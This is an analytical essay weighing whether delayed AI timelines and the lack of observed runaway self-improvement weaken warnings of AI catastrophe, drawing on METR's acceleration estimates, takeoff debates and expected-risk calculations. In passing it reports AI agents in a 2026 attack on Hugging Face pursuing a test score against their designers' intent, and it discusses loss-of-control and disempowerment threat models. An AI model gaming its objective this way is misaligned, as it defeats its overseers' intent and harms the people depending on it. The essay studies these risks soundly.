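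If the *AI 2027* team really thought of it as an 80th-percentile scenario, they gave progress that fast only a 20 per cent chance, and its failure to arrive should count little against them. Their more serious miss came to light in November 2026, when they inferred a large speed-up from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 per cent. If METR is right, that was a serious failure, and anyone who had put the chance at 20 per cent should gain credibility relative to them by a factor of five. But they had expected too little progress, so the error gives little support to a critic who says that they always exaggerate.

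### The boy who cried wolf

Most of the public never sees the probabilities attached to AI forecasts. Toner told Lovely that the aggressive timelines of some safety advocates were setting them up for a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". The villagers in the fable were right to trust the boy less after his false alarms, but they should have had another way to find out about wolves.

The damage can also spread to people who never raised the false alarm. Readers of *AI 2027* included Vice President Vance, and by Marcus's account Krishnan was furious when Kokotajlo revised his date. An official who feels misled by one group may not listen to the next, even if its members had always predicted 2040. Corrections do little to help. In comments on a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, its authors say they contacted each publication whose coverage they thought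 was wrong. Only one replied, and it denied any mistake. Toner's worry is therefore well founded even if every forecast was reasonable, and it gives advocates a strong reason not to put a year in a title.

### Whether advocates just move the date

A harsher charge is that safety advocates push back the date whenever it gets close, so that nothing can prove them wrong. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but it is suspicious if the revisions always go in the same direction, because someone who expects to add a year to their forecast next year should add it now.

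Kokotajlo's dates do not follow that pattern. His median moved earlier by decades between 2018 and 2022, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In August 2021 he expected AGI in about eight years, and in January 2026 in about five. The critics' best evidence is from 2025, when his date receded faster than time passed. Lifland, by contrast, moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests he had been too slow to accept short timelines. Some of his later changes came from correcting his group's model. When forecasts swing by several years within months, partly because of errors in a model, nobody should plan around any one of them.

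The charge that these warnings can't be proven wrong is more persuasive when it concerns the danger itself. A forecast of AGI by 2027 can fail, but one uneventful year can't refute the claim that sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous. Other evidence could still weaken the warning. If companies kept adding computing power for many years and AI stopped improving anyway, dangerous systems might never arrive. If AI matched top experts in every field, worked for years with little supervision and still let people correct it, that would be more direct evidence, because the warning is about losing control.

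Advocates have said in advance what would change their dates. For its scenario to stay on schedule, the AI Futures Project wanted to see AI complete programming tasks of about three working weeks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue. It added that even this would probably not settle whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay forecasting AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

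People who warn of AI catastrophe have been much less precise about what would make them drop the warning. When a reader of the *Clarifying* post asked how the chance of doom had changed, the reply was that bad news about governance and good news about the technology had roughly cancelled out. The good news included better methods for looking inside AI systems and a decent chance of building an honest AI that could help with safety research. So evidence does affect the estimate, but the reply includes no result that would be good enough to end the worry. Until advocates name one, critics can reasonably complain that this part of the warning is hard to test.

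The newest forecast has a smaller problem of the same kind, because it applies only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies pause some of their work in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, critics can say the forecast was wrong, and the forecasters can reply that its condition wasn't met. It would help to agree now on what counts as substantial.

### The critics' own forecasts

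Critics made forecasts too, and the claim that progress had stalled has held up poorly. Karpf suggested in August 2025 that AI was following an S-curve, in which rapid growth gives way to an inevitable slowdown. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved faster since then. But he hedged by writing that progress "feels like" it was slowing, and he was right in his main prediction, that critics would spend months pointing out how far GPT-5 fell short of its advertising.

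Marcus made a bolder forecast in November 2025, when he wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. He gave no probability, but his wording strongly suggests he was at least 95 per cent confident. If AGI does arrive by then, he should lose far more credibility than Kokotajlo would if 2027 passed uneventfully. If it doesn't, he will gain only a little, because Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought at the time that it probably wouldn't.

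Critics can avoid this sort of reckoning by never giving a date. Under *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptical forecast, a reply from the *AI 2027* side said that its authors all agreed timelines were longer than 2027 and asked for the critic's own 50 per cent date. That request is fair, because someone who says only that AGI is not imminent can keep saying it until AGI arrives, which makes the claim as hard to test as a warning with no date.

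More systematic comparisons also suggest that cautious forecasts of AI progress have recently been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he rated his own forecasts as too slow as well.

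Forecasters' accuracy has varied with the period and with what they were predicting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overshot on that year's benchmarks, and that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts. But forecasters that year underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. Some people concerned about AI risk have also made the critics' mistake of seeing a slump where there was none. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Rob Wiblin, a podcaster at 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on AI risk, concluded that AI was in a slump and later admitted he was wrong.

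None of this makes the warnings correct. Someone who misjudged the pace of AI, whether a critic of the warnings or an advocate who named too early a year, may still be right about whether people will be able to control it.

### What passes from the forecaster to the warning

How much a missed date should weaken a warning depends on why someone believed the warning. A reader who worried about AI only because Kokotajlo did should worry less to the extent that she now trusts him less. On the figures above, her trust should fall slightly if he gave the event a 20 per cent chance and it didn't happen, and a lot if he gave it 90 per cent. Someone who worried because nobody has shown how to control a system more capable than its makers has less reason to change her mind, because that argument doesn't depend on a date.

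The date and the warning do share one assumption, that developers will be able to build such systems at all. A delay of a year or two is weak evidence against that, while decades of failure despite continued investment would be strong evidence. *2025 in AI predictions* records a missed forecast that was very weak evidence about what was possible. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but Claude reportedly helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. McLau was wrong about the year and the company, but anyone who concluded from his miss that such problems were far beyond AI would have been more wrong.

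Mowshowitz concludes that only what happens next matters, not past predictive failures. That is good advice for people who can judge the arguments about AI directly, but most officials and voters cannot and have to decide whom to believe. For them, a record of forecasts with probabilities attached is some of the best evidence available, though it is more useful for deciding whom to trust on dates than for judging whether AI can be controlled.

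## Whether the absence of runaway self-improvement refutes the warnings

Critics have a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the date of any forecast. Many warnings describe a mechanism in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and people soon lose the ability to follow or stop what is happening. If that mechanism cannot work, moving a forecast from 2027 to 2035 does not correct it. By late 2025, critics could fairly say that nobody had seen the mechanism work.

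### One runaway model or many rivals

Sacks made this argument in his post after the launch of GPT-5, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints in full. He wrote that the "Doomer narratives" assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he saw a group of leading models with similar test scores, from companies that kept overtaking one another. He added that this "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off", and concluded that the narratives were wrong.

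Part of this is sound. A company whose AI was improving itself at runaway speed would not lose its lead within weeks, but the lead on Epoch's index was changing hands every few weeks. So no company had begun a rapid takeoff by August 2025. This doesn't show that none ever will, because Sacks gave no reason to think that a takeoff should already have started. He also admitted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

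*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Sacks was also reassured by human oversight, since people still had to give AI models context and check their work, and the models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. But an AI system can do harm without choosing its own goals, by pursuing an assigned goal in a way nobody wanted. Mother Jones cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents put a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted.

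### El Louadi's evidence

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) made the argument in more detail. It reviewed the previous three years and found no runaway improvement. People, not models, had come up with every major advance in how AI models are built, and experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off.

El Louadi also argued that progress was becoming more expensive. By his figures, annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. If AI were improving itself, he reasoned, each gain should have needed less human effort and computing power. Because the predicted phenomena had not appeared in sixty years, he called for a "Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe",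 which means lowering the estimated probability of such a catastrophe by as much as the evidence warrants.

MMLU cannot support the claim about diminishing gains, because scores were already close to the maximum. A gain of 16.1 points from GPT-3's 44 per cent eliminates 29 per cent of errors, while a gain of 3.6 points from GPT-4's 86 per cent eliminates nearly the same share, 26 per cent. The spending figures are also shaky, since El Louadi took them mostly from firms that track investment deals, and investors' money pays for serving customers as well as for research.

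His paper includes a graph in which progress follows a smooth line with no sudden upturn. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power, not from measured results, using a standard formula for how a model's errors fall as computing power increases. The calculation leaves out better methods, so the line would have stayed smooth even if AI had been discovering them on its own.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. This contradicts El Louadi's claim that progress never sped up, but because people designed those models, it doesn't contradict his claim that AI had not improved itself.

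He is right that the absence of something can be evidence against it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the thing was to have appeared by then. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that runaway self-improvement is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that, if possible, it would start by November 2025. Its absence should lower her first estimate to 33 per cent. If her second estimate had been only 5 per cent, the first should fall to about 49 per cent. Most of the sixty years hardly count, because no computer could do any AI research then.

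El Louadi's conclusion is also narrower than his paper's tone suggests. It concerns near-term catastrophe, and he grants that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

### Why the feedback would start weakly

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. Those machines could design better ones still. Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms human engineers, so it implies very little about the years before such a machine exists.

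A weaker kind of feedback can begin earlier, when AI does part of the research, but at first the remaining human work limits it. Say a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on programming. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even instant programming would leave 60 days of other work. If AI could do 90 days of the work ten times as fast, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of more than five times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, after AI has taken over nearly every step.

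Even then, progress may not run away, because improvements tend to get harder to find. A company might take 12 months to develop one generation of AI, and each generation might let it work 50 per cent faster. If every generation required the same amount of work, the second would take 8 months and the third just over 5. At that rate, any number of generations would fit into three years. If each generation instead required twice as much work as the one before, the second would take 16 months and the third about 21, so progress would slow down even though AI was helping a great deal.

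Runaway improvement requires the help from AI to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. El Louadi is therefore right to ask about rising costs, although his figures aren't enough to answer the question.

### Sudden and gradual takeoff

Safety advocates disagree about how abrupt a takeoff would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sudden one. He has compared AI to a pile of nuclear fuel, which does little until a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. He also points to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually led to spacecraft. On this view, the world might look ordinary until shortly before the takeoff, and a single system might then gain an overwhelming lead.

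Paul Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff. He argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, people will already be using one that is mediocre at it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than 20 years, so even his slow takeoff would mean faster growth than any in economic history.

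The gradual view predicted roughly what Sacks described for the years since 2023, with several companies at similar levels and AI becoming steadily more useful. Yudkowsky's view predicted less about this period, because it allows for a long quiet stretch before the takeoff. The close competition is only weak evidence against his picture of one system far ahead of the rest, because he expected that lead to appear only once the takeoff began.

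In late 2021 Christiano gave AI roughly an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky therefore deserves some extra credit, by a factor of about two, for thinking such a jump more likely, although a jump in mathematical ability isn't a takeoff.

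Sacks was thus attacking one side of an argument between people who all fear catastrophe. The other side's view was not obscure. El Louadi notes that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known book on the danger, already distinguished slow takeoffs from fast ones.

### Catastrophe without a takeoff

Some routes to catastrophe don't require self-improvement. For example, someone could use AI to help start a pandemic, and competition between companies does little to prevent such misuse and may make it worse. Sacks welcomed freely downloadable models that offer 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' ability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. If the best models become dangerous, downloadable models with similar abilities may follow soon afterwards, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

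*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI because it does the job better. AI produces more and more of the culture that shapes what people want. Governments come to rely on AI for administration and have less need of their citizens' consent. Eventually institutions stop serving human interests, and people no longer have the means to change them.

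Sacks approvingly quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a "balance of power" among many combinations of people and AI. In Kulveit's scenario, such a balance offers little protection because companies and governments hand decisions over to AI in order to keep up with one another. However, the scenario requires AI to outperform human experts in many fields, so a lasting plateau well below that level would make it much less likely.

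The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a route to catastrophe that could happen with less capable AI. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which arrives abruptly, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock. In her "perfect storm" scenario, these harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of people's rights. Each is possible with AI not much better than today's, so a plateau in AI progress would offer less reassurance about this route. The argument is weakest in claiming that these harms would lead to permanent collapse, since societies have survived many overlapping crises.

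Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios leave out most of what people do when something threatens them. The harms reinforce one another, he argues, but almost nothing counteracts them. Real societies have strikes, elections, boycotts and sometimes violent conflict, any of which could slow or reverse the spread of AI. He compares AI to a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. People's expectations of AI could change what happens, whether or not those expectations are accurate.

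Jedlička's objection makes a smooth loss of human power less plausible, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Resistance also works best while employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, and Kulveit argues that AI would erode that leverage. Even so, Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from social conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI, which could begin before the AI exists.

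### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

In the past year, evidence has emerged that part of Good's loop is operating. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, but said, "We are not there yet". It remained unclear how much AI was speeding up research that people still directed.

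The most thorough attempt at an answer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 or 3 times.

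METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested less dramatic explanations for Anthropic's rapid gains. The company might have spent unusually heavily on training its newest model, or simply caught up with its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

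Catching up is harder to dismiss. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR itself warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. It also warns that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on messier work.

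Anthropic's own estimates rose during the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document published with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that a later card gave about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. The estimates are not strictly comparable, but they show that the results depend heavily on the method.

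| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, as analysed by METR | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same approach with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| OpenAI's rate since August 2025, against Epoch's trend | About 1.2 |

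Employees' own impressions are much less reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR rightly treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its 2025 experiment, programmers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by 20 per cent when the tools had actually increased it by 19 per cent, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Newer models probably do help, but the benefit has become difficult to measure. In a follow-up by METR (2026), 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low.

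Output is also hard to interpret. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this meant researchers' effective output had at least doubled, but only if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

Another of Anthropic's measures rose even faster. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads its research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it by the end of that year. But Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and a few months of data cannot show whether the last and hardest parts of research will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

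Anthropic's redactions also make METR's main finding hard to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said the missing details could help other companies speed up. METR takes no money from AI companies but needs their permission to see internal data. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined.

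METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for drawing conclusions from a weak staff survey. In November, it said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe AI had doubled its pace of progress, a threshold that triggers stricter security under its own policy. By early November, it had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

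OpenAI reports more modest results. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

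OpenAI's overall pace has increased slightly, as measured by its internal version of Epoch's index. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year on that version since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year for the whole industry since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The two periods overlap, which may hide some of the speed-up. Most of OpenAI's researchers also credited people with the main ideas behind its latest models, although some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas with Codex, the company's programming assistant.

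A year later, El Louadi's claim that people supply the important ideas has held up fairly well, as has his observation that no AI improves itself without people. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But AI has probably sped up research considerably at one leading company while people were still in charge. A reader who doubted that AI could contribute much to AI research should now take Good's argument more seriously. El Louadi also asked for evidence that was "concrete" and "replicable", and outsiders can't replicate METR's finding while Anthropic keeps the data secret.

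Some safety advocates go much further than the evidence. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but a single doubling of speed doesn't show that further doublings will follow. METR saw no major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project. The pace would have to keep increasing as AI did more of the work to show that AI's help was growing faster than the difficulty of the research. The evidence fits Christiano's gradual view best so far, though some safety advocates had expected even less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

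Sacks's claim that no single model will run away from the rest can also be tested. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace but barely changed OpenAI's, and this continues, Anthropic should pull clearly ahead during 2027. If the companies instead stay close together while AI takes over more of their research, Sacks will have been right. Misuse and gradual disempowerment would then deserve more of the worry, since neither depends on one company pulling ahead.

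## Whether risk depends on eventual capability or on this year's pace

The critics' arguments so far have been about how fast AI is improving. Safety advocates answer that the danger comes from what AI will eventually be able to do, so a slow year may postpone it without making it much smaller. Russell made this point in the interview that Obsolete quotes, saying the case "isn't about imminence".

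### An asteroid due in 2067

Russell asked Lovely to imagine a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2067. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. He had used the comparison in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. There he put the impact in 2069 and predicted that a worldwide emergency project would begin at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

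His argument is that the right time to start preparing for a problem depends on both when it will occur and how long preparation takes. If preparing for AGI takes 20 years and AGI arrives in 2035, the work should have started in 2015. If a slowdown postpones AGI to 2045, the work should have started in 2025. People who start today are late either way, though less late after the slowdown. But if preparation takes only five years, the same slowdown moves the latest starting date from 2030 to 2040, and a government with other worries could reasonably wait a while.

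So the argument is strongest if preparation is slow, and news about the pace of AI is not evidence of how long preparation takes. Krueger told Lovely that international coordination may take decades. Past agreements suggest he could be right, but also that coordination can happen faster. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 13 years after scientists first warned about them.

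Technical preparation is harder to estimate. Russell argues that developers build machines to pursue a fixed objective and that, since people can't write down everything they care about, a very capable machine would pursue the wrong thing very effectively. He therefore doesn't think developers can add safety at the end. He wants the field to rebuild its foundations, which would presumably take longer than fixing a fault.

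Toner's version of the argument requires only a fair chance of AGI within 30 years, not a known date. In an essay from April 2025, Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, having "short timelines" meant thinking that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. People who thought so wanted to start work immediately on safety research, security at AI companies and international agreement about which systems were too dangerous to build. Their opponents saw no evidence that such AI would arrive within about 30 years and thought that preparing for it would waste time. Toner considers this disagreement perfectly sensible. But most forecasts now fall within the range that people used to call short.

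The asteroid comparison is partly misleading because the asteroid is certain to arrive. Astronomers can calculate its path, and nobody doubts that a large impact would be a disaster, but nobody can calculate when AI will become dangerous, or whether it will. People could also decide not to build dangerous AI. Early work on the asteroid would still be useful in 40 years because the rock will have barely changed, but AI may change so much in that time that people have to redo the work.

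### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overcrowding and pollution might be killing people on Mars in a few hundred years, but it wasn't productive to work on that yet.

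Ng repeated the comparison at a conference the next year, but *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He therefore agreed with Russell that the danger depends on what AI can eventually do. They disagreed about how far off that was and whether anybody could do useful work on it in the meantime.

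He suggested that AI might turn evil hundreds or even thousands of years from now, which now looks much too late. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of somebody with long timelines, and his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. For short timelines, it quotes a prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. These forecasts could all be wrong, but anyone who wants to wait because the danger is centuries away now has to explain why so many forecasters are mistaken.

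Russell also objects to the Mars comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what anyone would breathe. This better describes the effort going into AI, but it assumes that the settlers will suffocate unless somebody plans ahead. He and the critics disagree about whether AI would be similarly deadly by default.

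Overcrowding on Mars would also build up slowly, so the settlers could notice the problem and stop bringing people in. If AI becomes dangerous gradually and visibly, as Christiano's view of takeoff suggests it might, waiting for clear signs is less reckless than Russell's asteroid analogy implies. An abrupt change may leave no opportunity to notice the danger and respond.

Ng's more durable point was that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying, quotes a similar complaint by the computer scientist Michael Littman. Littman was happy for people to raise awareness and explore the possibilities, but he compared designing specific safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anybody had thought of cars.

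Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI safety researchers, including Yampolskiy, have published a great deal, but this doesn't show that the papers will help. Their better reply is that AI is already in use, so researchers can develop safeguards alongside it without waiting for a finished superintelligence. This argument has become much more persuasive since Littman spoke in 2015, because researchers can now study agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and no longer have to imagine everything about the systems they want to make safe.

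Some early work will still be wasted, and how much depends on the kind of work. A method for reading the internal workings of today's language models may be useless if dangerous AI works differently, but trained inspectors, a duty to report accidents and a working agreement between governments would be useful for almost any kind of AI. Even a high chance of waste need not rule a project out. A 50 per cent chance that a project will prove useless halves its expected benefit, but the project is still worth doing if success would bring more than twice what it costs.

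A slowdown makes such waste more likely. A commenter on a forum copy of *Broad timelines* accepts this but argues that most people should plan for short timelines, partly because safeguards are easier to design for a world that has changed less.

### Adding up the risk

Both analogies leave out most of the uncertainty, since the asteroid will certainly arrive and the crowds on Mars certainly won't arrive for a very long time. People who are unsure can divide the future into periods and add up the danger from each. "Dangerous AI" here means AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe if people lose control of it or somebody misuses it. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that developers first build dangerous AI in a certain period. If p is the probability that dangerous AI first arrives in a period and r is the conditional risk for that period, then:

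Total risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives dangerous AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, a 40 per cent chance of arriving later this century and a 20 per cent chance of not arriving this century.

| When dangerous AI arrives | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 40% | 15% | 6 points |
| 2036 to 2100 | 40% | 10% | 4 points |
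| Not this century | 20% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

She assigns a higher conditional risk to early arrival because people would have had less time to prepare. The example assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after dangerous AI arrives, so the 6 points are also her risk of a catastrophe by 2035.

Then she hears news of a stall. She asks how likely she would have been to hear it in each case. Perhaps she thinks the chance was 20 per cent if dangerous AI is coming by 2035, 50 per cent if it is coming later this century and 60 per cent if it isn't coming this century. She multiplies each original probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.08, 0.20 and 0.12. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.40, gives her new probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent.

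Her estimate of the risk by 2035 falls from 6 per cent to 3. Her estimate for later in the century rises from 4 per cent to 5, because some of the earlier risk has been postponed rather than removed. The total falls from 10 per cent to 8. By her estimates, the stall has halved the danger over the next decade but left four-fifths of the total, so a critic could truthfully cite the first figure and a safety advocate the second.

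All this assumes that news of a stall is fairly good evidence of slow progress. The reactions to GPT-5 suggest that people may report a stall when there isn't one. If people would report a stall almost regardless of the actual pace, the three likelihoods might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and she would learn very little from the news. Her new probabilities would be about 35, 43 and 22 per cent, her risk by 2035 would fall only to 5.2 per cent, and her total risk would be about 9.6 per cent.

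The zero in the last row of the first table is partly a matter of definition, since it excludes anything after 2100. It also depends on the assumption that weaker AI can't cause a catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative harms might not require AI much more capable than today's. If conditional risk in that row were 2 per cent, total risk would fall from 10.4 per cent to 8.6 per cent, so the result hardly changes.

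For some harms, pace itself matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert expected about two, the same as now, but saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would join them if AI progress is rapid. Experts who expected more democracies to become authoritarian argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance and censorship tools. Losing two democracies would be very bad, though not a catastrophe in the sense used here, and a slowdown would make it less likely by 2040.

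### Delay or ceiling

In the first update, 20 percentage points of probability moved away from arrival by 2035. Half of it went to later this century, where conditional risk is 10 per cent instead of 15, and this lowered total risk by only half a point. The other half went to "not this century", where there is no risk, and lowered total risk by one and a half points. Three-quarters of the fall therefore came from the possibility that AI had run into a capability ceiling, a limit on how able it will ever become, and that this limit is too low for it to be dangerous. (Strictly, "not this century" also includes a very long delay.)

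Different kinds of stall can have the same effect on the risk by 2035 but very different effects on total risk. This table keeps the starting beliefs and conditional risks the same and changes only what the news suggests.

| What the news suggests | Likelihood if AI arrives by 2035, later, or not this century | New probabilities | Risk by 2035 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news yet | | 40%, 40%, 20% | 6% | 10% |
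| Very little | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 35%, 43%, 22% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Delay only | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 3% | 9% |
| Some of each | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 20%, 50%, 30% | 3% | 8% |
| Mostly a ceiling | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 20%, 20%, 60% | 3% | 5% |

Someone who takes the news as a sign of a ceiling should halve her estimate of total risk, and someone who takes it as a sign of delay should lower hers by only a tenth. They could agree about every benchmark score and still disagree about this. (If a later arrival were no safer than an early one, pure delay would leave total risk exactly where it was.)

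Two of the best-known sceptics of language models think the models' limits would delay general intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jacob Browning wrote in 2023 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, and they wanted AI to learn from the world directly. LeCun said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), so he still expected it to arrive.

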